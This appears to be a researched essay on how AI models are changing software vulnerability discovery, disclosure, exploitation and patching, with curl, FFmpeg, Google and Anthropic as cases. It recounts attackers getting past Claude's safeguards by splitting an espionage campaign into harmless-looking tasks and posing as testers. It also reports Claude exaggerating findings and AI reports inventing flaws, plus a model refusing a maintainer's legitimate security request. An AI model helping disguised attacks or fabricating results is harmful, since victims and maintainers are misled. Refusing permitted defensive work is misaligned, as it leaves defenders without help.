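Companies that use AI models to scan their own software have patched it faster. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, its scanning product, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. It didn't report how severe the vulnerabilities were or how many findings customers ignored, so the figure is not a success rate. Anthropic's explanation for the speed is plausible. A company's engineers can change their own code directly, while an outside report usually has to wait for a volunteer. Mozilla also relied on a large paid staff to repair Firefox quickly.

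Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical severity. Its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers.

A company can also sort the findings before it involves maintainers. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, a system called MDASH cut thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports. A project can handle a small number of checked reports much more easily than the full output of a scan, but someone has to pay for the checking.

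Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October 2026 after finding that human checking was holding up its reports (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Projects that sign up get free scans and receive the results without human review. Maintainers can tell Anthropic which inputs an attacker could control and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports. The *OSS Scanner* page says the service is meant for projects that already keep up with their serious reports, and acknowledges that many projects do not.

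Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier. He said Anthropic's reports were now as good as those from people, and sometimes better, particularly when they came with a working exploit that an engineer could run immediately.

### curl and the slop reports

curl shows most clearly how the reports have changed, because Daniel Stenberg has written about them throughout. The project makes a program and a library for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. It had run a bug bounty through HackerOne since 2019.

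Language models made it easy to write a professional-looking vulnerability report without finding anything. The slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) include a report of a flaw in a function that did not exist, with an invented debugger session and crash. In December 2024, Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, warned that such reports looked plausible enough to take up maintainers' time, and that dealing with them alone and in private could wear people out.

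Stenberg tried requiring reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning them did little good because they could open new accounts.

AI tools also helped curl during this period. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of suspected problems he had found with AI-assisted code scanners. The list led to dozens of fixes, mostly for ordinary bugs. Rogers knew how to use the tools and checked what they produced. By January 2026, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

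But curl received far more nonsense, and it ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called the decision an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Rogers thought ending the bounty was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. The project also moved its security reporting to GitHub, but soon decided this was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

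### From bad reports to too many good ones

Low-quality AI reports then almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that by April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities. That share was at least as high as before AI reports became common. Ending the bounty may have helped by removing the reward for bad reports, but the models had also improved, and the two effects can't be separated using curl's figures.

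*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, May 2026) reports a single vulnerability. Stenberg had signed up for access to Mythos Preview, but after weeks of delay he was offered the option of having someone else run it on curl for him. He concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

One scan of one program is weak evidence about a model in general, and curl is an unusually hard target because so many people and tools have already examined it. The result also does not show that curl had few flaws left. Later that month, the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). In June, curl issued a release with 18 CVEs, a record at the time, according to AISLE (2026), which sells an AI system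 for finding flaws.

In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security also listed no findings. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, which led to six CVEs. AISLE has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the result shows that code can still have flaws when one tool finds none.

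AISLE sent curl a separate batch of 160 ordinary bugs, many with patches, and did not present them as vulnerabilities. This let the maintainers work through them without a deadline, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 25 September 2026. By then Rogers, who had joined AISLE, had written the fourth-highest number of changes to curl that year.

In May, the curl team estimated that it might publish 55 CVEs by the end of 2026. By mid-September, it had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting, according to Stenberg's email of 18 September. The number waiting for the next release reached 24 in October, a record for one release cycle, Stenberg wrote in an email on 9 October. According to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the team brought that release forward partly because of a flaw rated high, one of only three with that rating since 2021.

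Later that month, about ten new reports arrived each day over a weekend and the days after it. In an email of 24 October, Stenberg described a week spent mostly on sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them.

In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg no longer calls these reports slop and writes that they are "typically accurate and correct", though far too long. He adds that invented flaws have practically disappeared since the spring. Every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. He now complains that there are too many reports and that most of them matter little. The models often find strange combinations of options that make curl misbehave, and report them as vulnerabilities even though no real application is likely to use them.

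An accurate report can take longer to handle than a false one. According to Stenberg's slides, each issue takes hours to days, mostly spent understanding the problem and deciding whether it affects security. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. The slides also cite an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them for half an hour each would cost $128,000, not including any fixes.

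### Handling minor flaws in public

On 26 October, curl stopped keeping reports of low- and medium-severity flaws private. Reporters now post them publicly on GitHub, and only reports of high- and critical-severity flaws stay confidential. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of recent submissions were clearly below high severity.

The team hopes that more people will help to assess the reports and check the fixes before a release. Whenever curl published a batch of CVEs, researchers were already using AI to check the fixes for omissions and search the rest of the code for similar mistakes. Public reports give attackers slightly more time to use a flaw, but Stenberg accepts this because the flaws are minor. He had considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but reporters can appeal, and another organisation could then issue the CVE.

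The new process soon had a large test. On 5 November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, rating one medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdict:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

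Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 5 (11%) described a vulnerability. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the second figure. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year.

VulnCheck cites an earlier, partial count from curl as a reason to doubt Anthropic's 94.2% figure. The comparison is not quite fair, because OSS Scanner's findings had no outside review and were nearly all minor, while the firms mostly receive findings that look serious. But it does show that such figures depend heavily on who decides what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg welcomed the chance to fix bugs but said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

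### FFmpeg, Google and who should write the fix

The volunteers behind FFmpeg, an open-source library that much of the world's video software uses, had already objected to this division of labour in 2025. Google's Big Sleep agent had found a memory flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format used in 1990s LucasArts games. The developers fixed it but complained publicly about "CVE slop". They did not dispute the flaw itself, but objected that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to find obscure bugs in volunteers' code and leaving the volunteers to repair them against a deadline. They thought Google should send patches or money with its reports.

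Google's deadline is the usual 90 days. In July 2025, the company also began a trial of announcing that it had reported a flaw within a week of doing so, naming the software but giving no technical details. Supporters of deadlines argue that some developers would otherwise leave flaws unrepaired for years, and that users should know about a danger even when no fix exists. They also point out that an old file format can still be a risk, because an attacker can send such a file to a program that opens it automatically.

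Both sides have a reasonable case. A flaw can still do harm if its finder has more money than the maintainers, but setting a deadline doesn't give volunteers more time to fix it. The argument that finders should send patches is stronger now that a company can have AI draft them, as Google DeepMind was already doing with CodeMender.

Anthropic's terms for OSS Scanner partly match FFmpeg's position. Reports include a proposed patch when one is available, and findings Anthropic hasn't validated have no fixed deadline, although a 90-day period can begin if it later validates them. In curl's batch, some suggested patches were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November.

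## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An attacker with a similar model may also find a reported flaw before the maintainer fixes it. Better tools for finding flaws help whoever acts on the results first, and security specialists disagree about whether that will be attackers or defenders.

### The case for defenders

Attackers have traditionally had the easier job because they can choose among many targets and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everything all the time. In *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), Google called this the "Defender's Dilemma" and argued that AI could reverse it.

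Google argues that developers who scan each new version with AI before releasing it can remove flaws that an attacker could otherwise find, keep secret and use for years. Developers of closed-source software have a further advantage because they can give a model the source code, which outsiders usually can't do. Google also wanted security organisations to pool their data so that defenders would have better models than attackers.

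Google also reasoned that every attacker already has some skill, whereas tens of thousands of small organisations have little or no security knowledge, so a cheap AI expert would help defenders more than attackers. But it warned that AI could instead lead to another arms race and leave the dilemma in place.

Anthropic gave defenders better models through Project Glasswing. It expects software to become much safer in the long run, but it is more worried about the period before that, when people find flaws faster than they repair them.

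### Why attacks may outrun repair

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) is the best-known statement of the worry that attackers will gain more. Heather Adkins is a senior security executive at Google, so the dispute is not simply between Google and its critics.

Adkins and her co-authors point out that an agent can be useful to an attacker just by being faster than the best human hackers or working on more targets at once, even if it is no more skilled. By reducing the skill, cost and time an attack needs, AI could give ordinary criminals abilities that used to be rare. They also argue that defenders can no longer rely on having time to patch after a flaw becomes known, or on attackers being unable to use a flaw whose details are secret.

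Some of the essay's evidence is weaker than it looks. It presents the 54 flaws from DARPA's competition as new vulnerabilities found in four hours of computing, but the organisers had planted them, and the systems ran for about 143 hours. But the essay also cites real crimes, including an extortion campaign in which a criminal used Claude to break into networks, choose what to steal and decide how much to demand.

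Adkins and colleagues also expect defence to gain, in four overlapping stages:

1. AI lets many more people do vulnerability research and gives experts time for harder problems.
2. Companies turn the research into a routine operation, which the essay calls "VulnOps".
3. Developers find and repair flaws automatically before their software goes into use.
4. Organisations patch the software they run themselves, including other companies' products, without waiting for the vendor.

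They call all of this speculation. The fourth stage would address the slowest part of the process, but it needs reliable patches, and AI-written patches still often leave the flaw in place or break something else. Changing a vendor's program also raises questions of compatibility and liability for the customer.

Schneier has since questioned Google's point about skill. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), he observes that ready-made hacking tools already let people with little knowledge carry out attacks, and that AI is dramatically increasing the number of people who can. These people often don't belong to any professional community or follow its norms. If he is right, comparing how much AI helps today's attackers and defenders isn't enough, because AI will also add new attackers.

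### How large is the defenders' head start?

Having the source code gives defenders no advantage in open-source software, because attackers can read it too. The advantage may not be decisive in closed-source software either. For example, Google has caught a hacking group asking its Gemini model to help find flaws in software extracted from home routers.

Early access to strong models is an advantage, but probably a short one. Anthropic said in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Schneier doubts there was ever much of a lead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he writes that the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models is "just not true" and complains that Anthropic won't release details, but he gives no figures of his own. Anthropic cites two academic benchmarks on which Mythos Preview was the strongest model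 at developing exploits, though that is a different skill from finding vulnerabilities.

Restrictions on a model can also hinder defenders. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, was preparing a security fix for cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) says that Claude Fable refused his request to look for related problems because he was not part of Glasswing. He then used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, which found several, and an attacker could have switched models in the same way.

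The strongest argument for defenders is that they can scan code before releasing it. This can keep a new flaw from reaching users, as Google has reported with Chrome, but it doesn't fix the old versions that people are already running.

### What attackers have been seen doing

Much of what companies call AI-enabled hacking has little to do with finding flaws. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that attackers most often use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. They ask about the structure of a company's finance department to write more convincing phishing messages, or have a model write parts of their malware. OpenAI similarly said in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

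These uses can do a lot of harm, but they are weak evidence of whether attackers can find or exploit new vulnerabilities. Google's May report has separate evidence. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. A group that Google suspects of links to China used agent frameworks against a Japanese technology company, partly to find and confirm flaws automatically.

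Google also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A group of criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed the second login step on a popular administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google inferred AI's role with high confidence from the code, which had textbook formatting, a lot of explanation and an invented severity score. It did not see the criminals' conversations with a model, and the code can't show how much of the discovery the model made by itself.

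The attack may never have worked. Google told the software's developer about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the exploit's use, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered.

By September, Google was describing a bigger change, with criminals and states increasingly automating their attacks, as Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents. Google sees a great deal of malicious activity through Gemini and its incident-response work, so the trend deserves to be taken seriously. Google also sells protection against these attacks, and the companion post, *Outpace automated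 cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promotes its AI Threat Defense.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The most detailed public account of an autonomous attack is still Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences.

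People chose the targets and approved the major steps. Claude did most of the rest, including surveying networks, finding weaknesses, writing exploit code and collecting passwords and data. Quartz reports that Anthropic put the automated share of the campaign at 80–90%, with people needed at only a few decision points.

Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It exaggerated what it had found, reported passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as secret. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since someone had to check the results. Maintainers had the same problem with low-quality AI-generated vulnerability reports.

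Several security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Without them, outsiders could not confirm Anthropic's account. Beaumont also doubted that defenders needed to do anything new, because the attackers had mostly used open-source tools that security products could already detect.

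Anthropic said it had notified victims and worked with the authorities, but that doesn't address the complaint about public evidence. It first described the speed as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. The 80–90% figure remains Anthropic's estimate from its own records, and it depends on what counts as work. Choosing a victim may take a person five minutes and matter more than a thousand automated requests.

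### What the British agencies expected

In May 2025, before this campaign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an assessment of AI's effect on cyber threats up to 2027. The agency judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, so that attacks would become more frequent and intense. It considered fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%, and "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%.

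The NCSC also expected a growing divide between systems that kept up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not. On that view, AI could help well-run companies defend themselves while leaving everyone else worse off.

Models have since come closer to full automation, at least in simulations. The UK's AI Security Institute tests them on two "cyber ranges", which are simulated attacks with many steps. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. This is good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or mention whether anyone was defending the simulated networks, so we can't infer how often the model would succeed against a company whose staff were watching for intruders.

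The Five Eyes security agencies have also become less confident about long forecasts. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* quotes their warning that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years".

### How a fix gives away the flaw

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also reveals the flaw to everyone else. In open-source software, anyone can compare the code before and after a change. If the new version checks the length of a message before copying it, the old one probably didn't. An attacker can then work out what kind of message would trigger the flaw and try it on a computer that still runs the old version.

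People have worked backwards from patches to exploits for decades, but it took skill and patience. An agent can read the change, set up the old version and test its guesses, and it can do this for every change to thousands of projects. The patch also gives it a strong hint about the flaw, and such hints made a large difference in the 2024 tests by Kang's group. Schneier (2026) wrote in September that AI systems were good at this work, and agreed with Microsoft that the time available for patching had shrunk to "immediately".

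Some projects leave a fix public in their main code for a long time without releasing it, which can point attackers to the flaw. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with an Orca Security researcher who looks for such cases. The record of the change often includes the security advisory number, which makes the fix easy to find. Nisimi's automated scans returned thousands of results. Users can't protect themselves by updating, because the latest release still has the flaw.

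Madhavapeddy's experience with cohttp suggests that attackers may need even less than a patch. The flaw let visitors request files outside the folder that a web server was meant to share. Given a rough description of the problem, his own agent produced a working exploit in under a minute. He then posted the proposed fix publicly for review, and within about ten minutes his website was receiving requests that fitted the flaw.

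The timing is striking but doesn't prove that someone was watching the project. Automated scanners constantly try this well-known type of attack on web servers, so some of the requests might have arrived anyway. The test with his own agent is better evidence, because he knew exactly what information it had.

Madhavapeddy concludes that disclosure embargoes, which keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, no longer work. Embargoes protected users because the details of a flaw were hard to work out, but now a vague question on a mailing list may be enough to reveal them. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his remedy as faster patching and release. He acknowledges that this is easier for Google, which can send updates straight to Chrome users, than for OCaml's maintainers, who don't control the computers their code runs on.

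Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers no longer owe outside reporters special treatment, since both maintainers and attackers can get similar findings from a model. But he adds that attackers probably have the same trouble telling real flaws from false ones. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), which describes how VulnCheck reviews exploits that people post online, offers some support for this. Fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after a prominent flaw becomes public, and VulnCheck's usual reason for rejecting a posting is that it contains no exploit code.

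A case from October 2026 shows that secrecy still has some value. Researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to find flaws in PHP, the language behind WordPress and much of the web. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server. Wiz reported them on 24 August and PHP released the fix on 21 October, according to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026). Exploits were already circulating the night before the release, after a leak in the disclosure process, according to another post by Willison (2026). The embargo seems to have held for about eight weeks before it failed. Publishing everything in August would have left users exposed for much longer.

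### How soon attacks begin

If agents are making exploits faster to write, attacks should start sooner after a flaw becomes public. The published figures seem to contradict each other. They come from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck report (Garrity, 2026); *What 500,000 servers saw* (CrowdSec, 2026); *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, which uses data from the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026); and *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026).

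| Source | Exploited flaws counted | Time from publication to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Garrity | 495, first half of 2026 | Median 80 days; 23% on or before the first day |
| CrowdSec | 332, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day; 63% within a week |
| Pogorelec | Rapid7's data, third quarter of 2026 | 71% within a week |
| Heaton | 1,656 in a US government catalogue | Median 272 days; 47% over a year |

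Much of the difference comes from what each source measures. CrowdSec records attempted attacks on a network of real servers, so it can detect them early. Heaton uses the date CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed a flaw as exploited, which may be long after the first attack. CISA also started its catalogue only in late 2021, so any flaw from before 2020 shows a gap of more than a year.

Madhavapeddy also cites a figure from Mandiant, Google's security company, which put the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, compared with 63 days in 2018–19. On average, then, attacks began a week before the patch. But a few zero-days that attackers used secretly for months can pull the average below zero, so it doesn't show how quickly attackers can turn a published fix into an exploit.

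Changes within one data set are more informative. In VulnCheck's data, the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, which is consistent with attackers getting faster. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, close to VulnCheck's figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). Published CVEs rose by 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%.

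So the sharp rise in discoveries had not yet produced a matching rise in attacks. Garrity warns that it's too early to be sure, since exploitation often comes to light months or years later. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concludes that AI is already measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. VulnCheck later counted only the flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of 442. Garrity thinks that access to advanced models currently favours defenders. The figures give some support to that view, but they mostly cover reported flaws, so a flaw that a criminal found with AI and kept secret would not be counted as an AI discovery.

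### Patches that nobody installs

Most of the argument that defenders gain more assumes that people install the fixes. Verizon compared the flaws on organisations' systems with CISA's list of flaws that attackers were already using. Sultan (2026) reports in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* that organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of the listed flaws found on their systems, and that fixes were taking longer than before.

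Attackers were known to be using these flaws, unlike the obscure ones that curl's maintainers complain about. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* reports that the data came from more than 13,000 organisations and that the median repair took 43 days. Even the best-run organisations still had 60–70% of these flaws open after a week. According to CrowdSec's and Rapid7's figures, most attacks have begun by then.

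Developers can be much quicker to patch a flaw than some organisations are to install the fix. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, though that average can only include flaws they had already patched. Writing a fix a few days sooner does little for an organisation that takes six weeks to install it.

AI-assisted discovery also gives these organisations more fixes to install. Microsoft's July 2026 security update covered 622 vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop (2026), three times the previous record of 206, set a month earlier. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, received over 40 security reports in a month, compared with about 20 in the project's first ten years. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that GitHub now takes three to four weeks, instead of two or three days, to assign a CVE number,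 which identifies a vulnerability in the public catalogue. He releases fixes without waiting, but organisations that use CVE numbers to decide what to install may not notice the fixes until the numbers are assigned.

If attackers still rely heavily on old flaws, as Heaton's figures suggest, organisations could prevent many attacks by installing fixes that already exist. Automatic updates would help more with that than finding more flaws.

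### Proving that a flaw cannot exist

Proving that a program doesn't have a certain kind of flaw can also reduce the need for urgent patches. In formal verification, someone states a property precisely, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own data", and writes a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Such a proof can cover every input its assumptions allow, not only the ones somebody has tested.

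Until recently, formal verification took too much labor for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it found. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

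Proving that code has a stated property could favour defenders more clearly than faster bug-hunting does. No model can find a counterexample to a correct proof, whereas a scan can miss flaws that an attacker with a better model later finds. Reviewers also have less to do, because a computer checks the reasoning and they can concentrate on whether the stated property is the right one.

But the guarantees are narrow. For one library used with RISC-V chips, the proofs show that test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Those programs do only one thing at a time, so the result doesn't cover the kind of flaw that o3 found in the Linux kernel, where two connections interfered with each other. A proof of memory safety also wouldn't have ruled out the login bypass that Google attributed to AI-assisted criminals. That program handled its memory correctly,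 but its developer had made an exception for people who shouldn't have been trusted. And if Claude has to repair a library before it can prove anything about it, users still have to install the repaired version.
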